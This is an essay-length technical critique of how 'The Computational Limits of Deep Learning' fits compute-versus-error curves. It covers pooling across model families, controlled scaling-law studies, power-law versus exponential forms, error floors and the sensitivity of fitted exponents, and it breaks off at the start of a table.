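Several of the researchers behind *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* later founded Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a public database of models and their estimated training compute. The database is a natural place to look for missing compute figures, but it is not an entirely independent check, because the paper's dataset included some data from Computer Progress, the site where Thompson's group publishes its benchmark data. The paper's dataset also covered milestone systems from many fields, whereas an error curve needs many models tested on the same benchmark, including unremarkable ones.

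Benchmark scores have become harder to look up since Meta shut down its website Papers with Code in July 2025. The site ranked published results by benchmark, and Thompson and colleagues used it to check their scores. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), from a site that presents itself as a successor, reports that the leaderboards are gone and the old address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face. The data are still public, according to Coursera's *papers with code*, so researchers can use them to check older results.

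Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, announced on Hacker News in 2026 that he was reviving the site. AI agents read the papers and build the leaderboards, and he verifies the results. He had so far covered only high-impact papers with leading scores. Those papers are enough to find the best model on a benchmark, but fitting a curve to the whole field also requires results from models that never led a ranking.

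## Fitting one curve to many different models

Thompson and colleagues fitted one line to models that differed in design, training data and date. Some teams had wanted the lowest possible error, while others had wanted a model small enough to run on a phone. The slope of such a regression describes how error varied with compute across all the models. The gain any one team would get from training its own design with more compute may differ. Scaling-law studies measure that gain directly by fitting a curve to a single design at several sizes.

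### How the mix can change the slope

Suppose two teams each train a small and a large version of their own design, giving model families A and B. In both families, 16 times the compute halves the error, so each has a scaling exponent of 4. Family B uses more compute than family A. The table gives invented errors for the case where B's design is less efficient than A's and the case where it is more efficient, perhaps because it came later.

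| Model | Compute | Error if B is less efficient | Error if B is more efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| A, large | 16 | 20% | 20% |
| B, small | 16 | 32% | 16% |
| B, large | 256 | 16% | 8% |
| Exponent within each family | | 4 | 4 |
| Exponent of the line through all four | | 6.05 | 3.45 |

The two middle models use the same compute, so the regression line has the same slope as a line from the smallest model to the largest. In the first case, 256 times the compute divides the error by 2.5, which gives an exponent of log 256 / log 2.5, or 6.05. In the second case, it divides the error by 5, which gives an exponent of 3.45. Halving the error therefore appears to take 66 times the compute in the first case and 11 times in the second, although it takes 16 times within each family.

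In general, suppose every family f follows

log E = a_f − (1/α) × log C

with the same exponent α but its own constant a_f, which is lower for more efficient designs. The slope of the pooled line is then

−1/α + Cov(a_f, log C) / Var(log C)

The second term is zero if efficient and inefficient designs are spread evenly along the compute axis. Differences between families then scatter the points without changing the slope of the fitted line. The pooled exponent comes out too low if newer, more efficient designs also tend to use more compute, and too high if teams chasing records use a great deal of compute for small gains.

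Such effects could have been large in the ImageNet data, where compute explained 43% of the variance in performance in the 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* and 71% in the 2022 version. The 2022 version also reports a separate regression for the 10% most efficient models. Its exponent was 11.9, close to the 12.1 for all models, so the mixture of record attempts and ordinary models probably does not explain the result. But both regressions pool different model families, so neither measures how much a single design improves with more compute.

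### Gwern's objection

In July 2020, Gwern criticized the paper's choice of data as well as its missing references. The papers he listed reported controlled experiments on fixed designs, whereas he thought this paper used data points picked at random from the literature.

Another reader later defended *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in a forum thread about the paper. The reader pointed out that its tables compared it with earlier scaling work, and asked whether Gwern had criticised it without reading it. Gwern replied that those tables were in the July 2022 version, which did not exist when he wrote his criticism, and the reader apologised. In the same reply, Gwern said the authors might have added the references because of his comments.

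The reference list of the 2020 version supports Gwern's claim. None of its 97 entries is by Joel Hestness, Jonathan Rosenfeld or Jared Kaplan, who had led the best-known scaling experiments up to then. The 2022 version compares the study with 13 others, including work by all three.

### What the controlled experiments found

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained models on increasingly large portions of the available data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, error fell as a power of the amount of data. Better designs lowered the error but did not seem to change the exponent. If that holds generally, families form parallel lines, as in the invented example, and an innovation moves the field from one line to a lower one.

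Two years later, in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness and colleagues used such curves for much the same purpose as Thompson and colleagues. They estimated that passing human accuracy and reaching targets set by experts would require datasets 33 to 971 times as large, depending on the task, and models 6.6 to 456 times as large. Training compute grows roughly with the product of dataset size and model size.

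In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data together on ImageNet and other benchmarks. They fitted an equation to the results from the smaller combinations and used it to predict the error of the larger ones to within a few per cent on average. This forecasting test appeared before the study by Thompson and colleagues, who relied on ImageNet more than on any other benchmark.

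In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their test loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the next word. Loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050.

The philosopher Toby Ord inverted this exponent in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as accuracy to the power 1/0.050, or 20. Halving the loss then takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million. This agrees with the original graph, where loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. The same calculation gives an exponent of 11 for data and 13 for the number of parameters. Ord concluded that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

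Controlled experiments can thus support a conclusion as pessimistic as that of Thompson and colleagues, so the dispute over method does not divide optimists from pessimists. But the 20th power for language and the ninth or twelfth for ImageNet measure different things. Nobody can predict every next word, so part of the language loss cannot be removed, and halving the total means eliminating more than half of the rest. A small fall in loss can also accompany a large gain in usefulness. Ord allows for this in the Forethought essay, noting that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures.

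### The authors' reply

In the 2022 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson and colleagues defended their approach mainly by arguing that experiments on one design miss innovations. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, studied only language models trained with Adam, one of several procedures for adjusting parameters. Thompson and colleagues also saw an advantage over historical surveys that mix benchmarks. In those surveys, compute could have risen either because one task needed more of it or because researchers had moved to more demanding tasks, such as Go.

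By this reasoning, the field should improve faster with compute than any single design, because it benefits from both scaling and innovation. Some designs did improve more slowly than the field, but the authors acknowledged that others improved faster. They suggested that "scaling down" explained the faster designs' slopes.

Scaling up means adding compute to get below the previous best error, while scaling down means starting from a strong model and measuring how much worse its smaller versions do. When scaling down, a steep slope may only show that the small versions are bad. The authors imagined a leading model that would become useless if it were trained with one FLOP less. It would appear to scale extremely well. They saw the same problem in parallel computing, where a program that "scales well" across 128 processor cores can still be slower than a different program running on one.

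They then compared the field with several families of image classifiers. They counted operations per network pass because the other papers did not report enough to calculate training compute. This is why the exponent for the field differs slightly here from their main estimate of 12.1. The last column follows from the exponents and is not in the paper.

| Models | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
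|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 5.3 | 39 times |
| Whole field | 12.2 | 4,700 times |
| EfficientNet | 12.3 | 5,000 times |

If NASNet's trend continued, a NASNet with as much compute as XCiT-L24, one of the largest vision models, would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the 9.0% record at the time. No NASNet had come close, which the authors took as strong evidence that the family's trend does not hold at larger scale. ResNet, an influential design from 2015, also had a steeper slope than the field as a whole, but its models were no longer competitive.

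Google's EfficientNet family had the lowest known error, or close to it, at most amounts of compute, so its small versions were not bad. Its exponent was almost the same as the field's, and the authors took this as a sign that it uses many of the field's important innovations. They concluded that their own curve gives a better long-term view.

### Does the pooled curve forecast better?

Showing that would require fitting both kinds of curve to models published before some date and checking which better predicts the results of later models, but the reply does not do this.

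The 6.85% is for a model that, as the authors say, is hypothetical. Perhaps someone trained a very large NASNet and got disappointing results, or perhaps nobody tried because researchers had moved on to other designs. Even a disappointing result would not favour the pooled slope, because ImageNet has only about 1.2 million training images and many wrong labels. Any design, and the field as a whole, will therefore eventually gain less from extra compute than a straight line predicts.

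The warning about scaling down is sound, but it concerns how a team trains its small models, since a line between a small and a large model has the same slope in either direction. The slope is misleading if, for instance, the team tunes its training settings for the largest model and reuses them for the others. A team can avoid this by tuning each size separately, then check the curve by fitting it to the smaller models and predicting the largest model's error. If the small models were poorly trained, the predicted error will be too low.

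The low-compute end of the pooled sample includes early networks such as AlexNet, which had high errors for their compute by later standards. These networks make the pooled line steeper, just as bad small versions do within a family. When Thompson and colleagues added a yearly efficiency trend, the ImageNet exponent rose from 12.1 to 15.5.

EfficientNet is their best evidence, since it suggests that the pooled slope is close to what a well-designed family gains from compute. But it also raises a problem for the rest of the reply. They pooled many teams' models to include innovation, and if innovation had made the field's slope steeper, the field's exponent should be clearly lower than EfficientNet's, but it is only 0.1 lower. Either innovation added little, or something else in the pooled data, such as compute-heavy record attempts, cancelled its effect.

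A within-family curve is a poor guide to the field over a decade because it assumes that designs stay the same, and they change. The pooled curve instead assumes that new ideas will keep arriving in the same proportion to compute as before. The data don't establish either assumption.

### Observational scaling laws

Researchers could combine the two approaches later, once there were enough families of language models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies a three-step method to 77 models from 21 families.

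1. Summarise each model's scores on standard benchmarks in a few numbers. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. They treated these three numbers, S, as the model's capabilities.
2. Relate capabilities to compute separately in each family: S = θ_f × log C + ν_f. The coefficients θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently family f turns compute into capability.
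3. Relate capabilities to the error E on a harder task with one curve for all families: log(E/(1 − E)) = b·S + c.

The differences between families thus enter only in the second step, and the third can use every model.

Ruan and colleagues normally fitted the third step to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's small Llama 2 7B model, which used 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted the performance of the 30 models trained with more. They included four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute because too many of the smaller models already scored almost perfectly. Predictions from capabilities were much more accurate than predictions from training compute. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models.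 By September they had checked these against 20 new models, including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B, and they held up well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also ranks observational scaling laws above those based on compute or parameter count for predictive accuracy.

These tests are evidence against pooling models by compute alone, at least for language models. But Thompson and colleagues asked a harder question. The third step requires the new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so the model must already be trained. Predicting from a planned amount of compute requires the family's own coefficients, and most families have only three to five models from which to estimate them.

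### A shared slope with separate starting points

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced the number of models needed. Each family has its own constant for each skill, but all families share the slopes:

skill = a_f + b₁ log s + b₂ log t + b₃ log s × log t

Here s is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens, which are the words or word fragments in the training text. One model is enough to estimate a new family's constant. In the invented example, a regression on compute with a shared slope and a separate constant for each family gives the correct exponent of 4 in both cases.

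To test the method, Maia Polo and colleagues hid all but the smallest model of a family and predicted the larger models' scores on 12 benchmarks. *Sloth* often had lower errors than the alternatives, which included a single curve relating scores to compute across all families. But on some benchmarks, a version with the same constant for every family did about as well as the full one. That version still treated model size and data as separate inputs, so pooled curves may do poorly partly because they combine the two into a single compute figure. The method usually needs at least one model from the family, and its most flexible version may fail for a model very different from those in the sample.

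Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) later extended this approach in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, treating each family's constants as random draws from a distribution estimated across all families. This lets them give a prediction interval for the score of a model nobody has evaluated. They consider a single global curve inadequate, but they also criticise Ruan and colleagues for using so many separate coefficients that the predictions suffer. This paper shares several authors with *Sloth*, so the two are not independent support for the approach.

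Thompson has since adopted separate terms as well. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) related training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They included separate terms for the developer and the release period. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency still used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

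The slope also depended on which models they included. They measured performance in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. An increase of one unit raises a model's accuracy from 50% to about 73%. The last column of the table follows from their slopes and is not in the paper.

| Models from major developers | Number | Rise in log-odds per tenfold increase in compute | Compute needed for one unit |
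|---|---|---|---|
| All | 122 | 0.885 | 13 times |
| Half with less compute | 61 | 1.096 | 8 times |
| Half with more compute | 61 | 0.467 | 140 times |

Using the slope for all 122 models to project the largest ones would underestimate the compute needed by a factor of about ten. The exact ratio is uncertain because each half is small and Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of compute for many of the large proprietary models. But developer terms alone evidently do not make one slope valid at every scale.

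### Forecast errors in controlled experiments

Predictions are most accurate when one team controls everything except scale. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new formula for how loss depends on model size and data, fits it only to training runs that used less compute, and tests it on 112 that used more. The new formula's average error was 0.60%. The widely used Chinchilla formula, which adds separate terms for model size and data, had an error 3.9 times as large on the same runs, so the choice of formula matters even in controlled experiments.

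These are errors in predicting loss, and benchmark scores are harder to predict. Small models often score zero on a difficult benchmark, which leaves nothing to fit. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses this by giving the models varying amounts of help. It fits accuracy as a function of both compute and the amount of help, using only the smallest models of a family, and then predicts the larger models' accuracy without help.

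One could also apply the shared-slope method to the ImageNet data of Thompson and colleagues, after sorting the 80 models with data on network operations into families. A family with only one model would add nothing to the slope estimate. SQuAD and CoNLL, with 12 models each, probably have too few for this method. The result would show how much existing designs gain from more compute, but a projection for the whole field would still need a separate estimate of how much more efficient future designs will be.

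## Choosing the shape of the curve

Two equations can fit the same models' results about equally well and still give very different estimates when extrapolated. The 2022 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* estimates that reaching 1% error on ImageNet would take 10^33 FLOP if compute grows as a power of performance and 10^92 FLOP if it grows exponentially with performance. The paper favors the power law, partly on theoretical grounds and partly because it explained more of the variation between models.

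### The fourth-power argument

Both versions argue that compute must grow at least as the fourth power of performance. The argument has three steps.

1. Root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared difference between predictions and true values. In general it falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples.
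2. Neural networks benefit from having more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data.
3. The cost of training grows with the number of parameters times the number of examples. Four times as many of each makes training 16 times as expensive.

Performance, P, is one divided by the error, so n grows as P^2 and compute, which grows as n^2, grows as P^4. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

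The result depends on how error and the number of parameters scale with n. If error falls as n^−r and the number of parameters grows as n^q, compute grows as n^(1+q), or P^((1+q)/r). The table gives the scaling exponent for several values of r.

| Error falls as | Exponent if parameters stay fixed | Exponent if parameters grow in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|
| n^−0.1 | 10 | 20 |
| n^−0.5 | 2 | 4 |
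| n^−0.65 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| n^−1 | 1 | 2 |

### Does the bound hold for classification error?

The first step concerns root mean squared error, but the ImageNet curve uses the share of wrong answers. The 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* connects the two in a footnote by writing each label as a list of numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. If a model's answer takes the same form, a wrong answer differs from the label in two places and a right answer in none, so the mean squared error is twice the error rate.

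This connects the error rate to the mean squared error rather than to its root. If the root falls as 1/√n, the mean squared error and the error rate both fall as 1/n, so the exponent is 2 instead of 4.

The 2022 version specifies that performance in this argument means one divided by the root mean squared error. It extends the result to smooth error measures averaged over examples, including cross-entropy, which many classifiers are trained to minimise. Top-1 error is not smooth, because a tiny change in a model's probabilities can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

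Classification can also be easier than estimating probabilities, because a classifier only has to rank the right class first. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, studied classifiers that estimate the probability of each class and pick the most likely one. They showed that when few cases are nearly tied between classes, the error above the lowest achievable rate can fall faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and under some conditions faster than 1/n. So 1/√n is evidently not a general limit for classification, though it is unclear whether photographs meet those conditions.

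Other theory suggests slower progress. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) reviews several derivations, including some in which error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. The derivation they consider more relevant to deep learning assumes a practically unlimited model, and error then falls roughly as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. If d = 10 and parameters grow in proportion to data, compute would grow as the 20th power of performance.

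Measurements can also differ from 1/√n. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) reports a data exponent of about 0.65 for image models trained at Google, which would put the scaling exponent at about 3. The gap between the measured ninth power and the theoretical fourth power is therefore a weak reason to expect large improvements, since the theoretical figure could as easily be 2 or 20.

### Must parameters grow with data?

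The paper illustrates the second step with a simulated linear regression in which only 10 of 1,000 candidate parameters matter. A model with only those ten parameters needs 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy. Ordinary regression on all 1,000 needs 1,500 observations to match it. The lasso, a method that pushes unneeded parameters to zero, needs 175, but it still has to process all 1,000 parameters. The paper compares deep learning to the lasso because both are flexible and make reasonable use of data but require a lot of computation.

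The example shows why flexible models need more compute, but not why parameters must grow with data, since the number of candidates stays at 1,000 however many observations there are. If compute is the number of candidates times the number of observations, it grows only as the square of performance in this example. In ordinary regression, error is proportional to √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters and n is the number of observations, so if d grew as fast as n, as the argument assumes, the error would not fall at all.

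Large image models give better evidence that a network can set a record without having more parameters than training examples. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) trained networks with 5 million to 1.84 billion parameters on between 1 million and 3 billion images. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The largest network had fewer parameters than training images and set an ImageNet record of 9.55% error.

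The fourth power only requires parameters and data to grow in proportion, and the results give this some support. Small models stopped improving when Zhai and colleagues gave them more images, so the model had to grow with compute to stay on the best error-versus-compute curve.

Within limits, a small model can make up for its size with more training. Zhai and colleagues compared a model with 5.5 million parameters to one with 303 million, which needs about 49 times as many operations per image. In one test, they froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its output, using ten labelled ImageNet pictures per class. To match the larger model's error on this test, the small model had to be trained on nearly 100 times as many images, or about twice the larger model's compute. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet, about 20 times as many images were enough, or 0.4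 times the compute. The compute ratios follow from the paper's figures but are not in the paper itself.

Choosing better data can also change the relationship, because the 1/√n bound assumes randomly drawn examples. When Zhai and colleagues switched from one Google image collection to a larger one without training for longer, ImageNet accuracy rose by about 1% for both a small and a large model. This kind of gain lowers the curve without making it much steeper. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) also fits curves to experiments in which each dataset size used the most useful subset of examples. These curves can have a different slope from curves for random samples.

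Even a valid fourth-power bound would not favour the power law over an exponential curve, since exponential growth eventually exceeds any power. The 2022 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* notes that deep learning might need exponential increases in computing power, as weather prediction has. It cites *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a manuscript by Thompson, Shuning Ge and Manso released in 2022, which studies how outcomes in other fields, including weather prediction, chess, Go and oil exploration, depend on computing power.

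### How well the two forms fit

The choice therefore depends mainly on the data. The table shows how much variance each form explained. The 2022 version does not give figures for its exponential fits to hardware burden.

| Version and benchmark | Measure of compute | Models | Power law | Exponential form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, ImageNet | Network operations | 51 | 43% | 36% |
| 2022, ImageNet | Network operations | 80 | 71% | 62% |
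| 2020, ImageNet | Hardware burden | 13 | 45% | 48% |
| 2020, MS COCO | Hardware burden | 33 | 29% | 27% |
| 2020, SQuAD 1.1 | Hardware burden | 16 | 68% | 76% |
| 2020, CoNLL 2003 | Hardware burden | 13 | 42% | 41% |
| 2020, WMT 2014 | Hardware burden | 13 | 52% | 49% |

The power law fits clearly better only in the two network-operations rows. With hardware burden, the exponential form fits better on ImageNet and SQuAD and slightly worse on the other three benchmarks.

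Even the clear lead is partly an effect of the units. The power law's percentage is the share of variance explained in the logarithm of the error, while the exponential's is the share explained in the error itself, so the two are not directly comparable. The typical gap between the fitted curve and the data is easier to compare. In the 2022 network-operations fits, the gap for the power law is 0.051 on the logarithmic scale, or about 12% of the error. For the exponential it is 2.5 percentage points, which is also about 12% for a model with 20% error. The paper describes the two fits as roughly equivalent.

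The projections are far from equivalent. These are the 2022 figures, in FLOP:

| Benchmark | Error target | Power law | Exponential form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5% | 10^26 | 10^30 |
| ImageNet | 1% | 10^33 | 10^92 |
| MS COCO | 30% | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| MS COCO | 10% | 10^31 | 10^49 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 2% | 10^29 | 10^51 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 1% | 10^32 | 10^88 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 2% | 10^39 | 10^61 |
| CoNLL 2003 | 1% | 10^50 | 10^120 |

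The two forms give increasingly different compute estimates as the target error moves away from the data. The estimates differ by only a factor of ten for 30% error on COCO, where the best model had 38.7%, but by 59 orders of magnitude for 1% error on ImageNet.

### Two equations called exponential

Both versions use the word "exponential" for two different equations. With E for the error rate and C for compute, they are

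E = a − b × log C

and

1/E = a + b × log C

Compute is multiplied by the same factor for each percentage point of error removed in the first equation, and for each unit of performance gained in the second. The ImageNet regressions on network operations use the first equation, although the text describes them as testing whether compute grows exponentially with performance, which is the relationship in the second equation.

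The 2020 hardware-burden regressions use the second equation. The table of coefficients has the heading "Error rate", but the slopes are positive, which would mean that error rises with compute. The headings of this table and the power-law table seem to be swapped. The coefficients make sense with 1/E on the left-hand side.

The two equations imply very different amounts of compute for further progress. In the 2020 version of the first, error falls by 0.06 for each tenfold increase in compute. Going from 11.5% to 5% error is a fall of 0.065, so it takes 0.065/0.06, or 1.08, tenfold increases, which is about 12 times the compute. In the second, performance (1/error) rises by 0.87 for each tenfold increase. The same improvement raises performance from 1/0.115 to 1/0.05, or from 8.7 to 20, which takes 11.3/0.87, or 13, tenfold increases. The next table compares these results with the power-law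 ones. All four calculations use the paper's rounded coefficients.

| Equation | Measure of compute | Increase in compute from 11.5% to 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, fitted to E | Network operations per pass | 12 times |
| Power law | Network operations per pass | 1,800 times |
| Power law | Hardware burden | 150,000 times |
| Exponential, fitted to 1/E | Hardware burden | 10^13 times |

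Some of the spread comes from how compute is measured, but the two power-law results differ by a factor of only about 80, while the two exponential results differ by a factor of nearly 10^12.

The first equation is the most optimistic of the four, and it predicts negative error once compute is high enough. Under this equation, cutting error by one percentage point always takes 10^(0.01/0.06), or about 1.5, times the compute, whether the error falls from 30% to 29% or from 2% to 1%. With an intercept of 0.31, the predicted error reaches zero after 0.31/0.06, or about 5.2, tenfold increases from one gigaflop per pass, which is about 150,000 gigaflops. The 2022 coefficients have the same problem, with zero error at about 10 million times AlexNet's compute.

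The 2022 projections evidently come from the second equation. Under the first equation, cutting error from 9% to 5% and from 5% to 1% would each multiply compute by the same factor, because both steps remove four percentage points. The published compute figures rise by a factor of 10^6 in the first step and 10^62 in the second. The second equation gives unequal factors because performance rises by 9 units in the first step and 80 in the second.

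The paper compared the power law with one exponential equation but projected with another. The lead of 71% over 62% counts against the equation in which error falls to zero, but is not evidence for or against the one that gives 10^92 FLOP.

### Curves with a floor or a bend

All these equations have the same shape from the smallest model to the largest, but measured curves often bend. Zhai and colleagues found that a power law described the best vision transformers over more than two orders of magnitude of compute. At the high end, error stopped falling as fast as the power law predicted. At the low end, it was lower than predicted, since even a model that always guesses the most common class gets some answers right. They added a constant for each effect:

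E = a × (C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant c is the error floor, and d flattens the curve at very low compute. Solving for compute gives

C = (a/(E − c))^(1/b) − d

so the compute required grows without limit as the target approaches the floor.

A small change in the floor can therefore have a large effect on a projection. Suppose that halving the removable error always takes 16 times the compute, and that a model with 11.5% error has to reach 5%. With no floor, this takes 28 times the compute. With a floor of 3%, the removable error has to fall from 8.5 points to 2, which takes 4.25^4, or about 330, times the compute. A floor of 4% raises this to 3,200 times and a floor of 4.5% to 38,000 times. Models with errors well above 10% give little information about which of these floors is right.

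A floor can result from keeping part of the training setup fixed, as well as from faulty labels. Zhai and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters for different lengths of time and published its errors on the ten-pictures-per-class test. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Training steps | Error | Apparent exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 23.6% | |
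| 400,000 | 18.7% | 5.2 |
| 1,200,000 | 16.7% | 9.7 |
| 4,000,000 | 15.7% | 19.5 |

Each step uses the same number of images, so compute grows in proportion to the number of steps. The exponent seems to become almost four times as large, but much of this is because the model has reached the limit of what a network of its size can learn. A model nearly twice as large reached 15.1% error, so a floor fitted to one network is not the floor for the whole field. Zhai and colleagues warn that their results may not apply beyond the sizes they studied or to other designs.

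More general equations let the curve bend without fixing where the bend occurs. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared four equations, which they number M1 to M4, and Caballero and colleagues later added a fifth. In the table, x is a measure of scale, such as compute or the number of training examples.

| Name | Equation | Shape on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | E = βx^(−c) | Straight line |
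| M2 | E = E∞ + βx^(−c) | Straight line that levels off at the floor E∞ |
| M3 | E = β(1/x + γ)^c | Straight line that levels off in a different way |
| M4 | (E − E∞)/(E₀ − E)^α = βx^(−c) | Starts near the error of random guessing, E₀, and levels off at E∞ |
| Broken power law, one bend | E = a + bx^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f) | Two nearly straight parts joined by a bend, then a floor |

M1 is the power law that Thompson and colleagues used. Later studies of language models fitted log-odds curves, which are a special case of M4 with α and E₀ equal to 1 and no floor. In the broken power law, d is the position of the bend, c₁ is the change in slope, and f determines how gradual the change is. Each additional bend adds another factor of the same kind.

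To show why M2 can fail, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used an artificial problem with two classes and 20% random labels, so that the true error floor was known exactly. The error at first stayed near the level of random guessing, then fell quickly, and only later followed a power law towards the floor. M2 was accurate only when fitted to data from the last stage, whereas M4 worked in all cases.

### Testing on larger models

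A more flexible equation will nearly always fit past results better, so a good fit is a poor reason to trust its predictions at higher compute. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend fitting each equation to only the smaller runs and choosing the one that best predicts the larger runs.

They demonstrated the difference by fitting M2 to a vision transformer's results from training on up to 500 million images, then predicting its error after one to two billion. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly coincided on the fitted data. An exponent of 0.24 gave the best fit, but one of about 0.40 gave the best predictions. For a single model, compute is proportional to the number of images, so halving the removable error would take about 18 times the compute with an exponent of 0.24 (2^(1/0.24)) and about 6 times with an exponent of 0.40 (2^(1/0.40)).

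They then ran the test on 72 image-classification tasks, each combining one of six networks with one of four image datasets and 5, 10 or 25 labelled images per class. M4 predicted best in more than 70% of them. In five translation experiments, the plain power law's predictions of the held-out loss were off by roughly 15% to 30%, and M4's by 1% to 3%. But M2 did about as well as M4 in language modelling, and M3 did as well on a set of other language tasks.

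On the same 72 image tasks, Caballero and colleagues found that their broken power law predicted best in 69%, compared with 14% for M4 and under 3% for the plain power law. It also predicted best in 75% of 20 language tasks. These percentages don't show the margins, some of which were small. With one vision transformer on a test of bird species, M4's prediction was off by 1.5% and the broken power law's by 1.7%. With another network on the same test, the plain power law was off by 9%, M4 by 3% and the broken power law by 2%.

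These tests are good evidence against relying on a straight line, but they extrapolate only a short distance. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues predicted results at up to twice the scale of the largest fitted run. Caballero and colleagues also report accurate predictions more than ten times beyond the fitted data. The 2022 projection for ImageNet extends 567 times beyond the best model for the first target and about 10^10 times for the second. A bend or floor anywhere in that range may not show up in the existing data, in which case no equation fitted to those data can reveal it.

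Neither version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* reports a test of this kind, but one would be easy to run on the 80 ImageNet models with data on network operations. A researcher could fit each equation to the 60 models with the least compute, predict the error rates of the other 20, and compare how far off the predictions are in percentage terms, so that differences in units don't matter. The test should include both exponential equations.

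### Recent practice

Later studies hold back the larger models to check the fitted curve. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fits the ImageNet error of models trained on both pictures and text, using only those below a compute threshold. At each level of compute, it keeps the lowest error for each design so that poorly configured runs do not affect the slope. The equation also allows for a flat region at low compute.

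*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits one equation that relates performance to three quantities, and compares its extrapolations with those of four other equations on image and language tasks. This avoids combining the quantities into one compute figure, but a forecaster must then specify future values for all three.

Another response is to predict a range of possible continuations instead of choosing a single curve. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) does this with a Bayesian method. It points out that most methods produce only a best estimate, with no indication of how far the true value might be from it. For the ImageNet projection, such a range could include curves that level off above 5% as well as curves that reach 5%.

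Exponents can be hard to determine even with current models. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fits scaling equations to 40 combinations of a model series and a benchmark task that involves answering questions about pictures. Some fitted exponents ended up at the limits the researchers had set, 0.05 and 10, and the paper cautions that the data may not determine the others either.

The same study gives direct evidence that some error persists as compute grows. It tracked individual questions across models and settings that used different amounts of compute to produce an answer, and classed about a third of the resulting sequences as ceiling-bound. In 85% of those sequences, accuracy stayed below 20% even in the quarter of settings with the most compute. These figures concern compute used to answer questions rather than to train models, so they cannot be used to set an error floor for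 the ImageNet curve. But they show how a benchmark average can combine questions that models answer more accurately with more compute and questions on which more compute hardly helps. As models solve the first kind, the second makes up more of the remaining error, and the curve flattens.

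## Estimating the exponent and its uncertainty

With a power law, the projected increase in compute depends only on the error target and one fitted number, the slope of the line. The exponent α is 1/β, where β is the slope without its minus sign. The slopes for deep learning benchmarks are shallow, so β is small, and a small mistake in β causes a large change in α. The table shows what happens if the true slope is 0.01 shallower than the estimate.

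| Slope | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the error | The same if the slope is 0.01 shallower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 16 times | 18 times |
| 0.11 | 9.1 | 550 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.07 | 14.3 | 20,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.02 | 50 | 10^15 times | 10^30 times |

The 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* gives the last three slopes to two decimal places. A slope printed as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so even without statistical uncertainty, the exponent could be anywhere from 40 to 67. In the 2022 version, the text rounds the ImageNet slope to 0.08 and reports an exponent of 12.5, while the table of results gives 0.082 and 12.1.

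Rounding also distorted the better-known Chinchilla formula for language models. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate one of the three methods behind it and found that the coefficients printed in the original paper were rounded enough to bias the formula's predictions substantially.

### The published exponents

The table gives the exponents from both versions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

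| Benchmark and measure of compute | Models (2020) | Exponent (2020) | Models (2022) | Exponent (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
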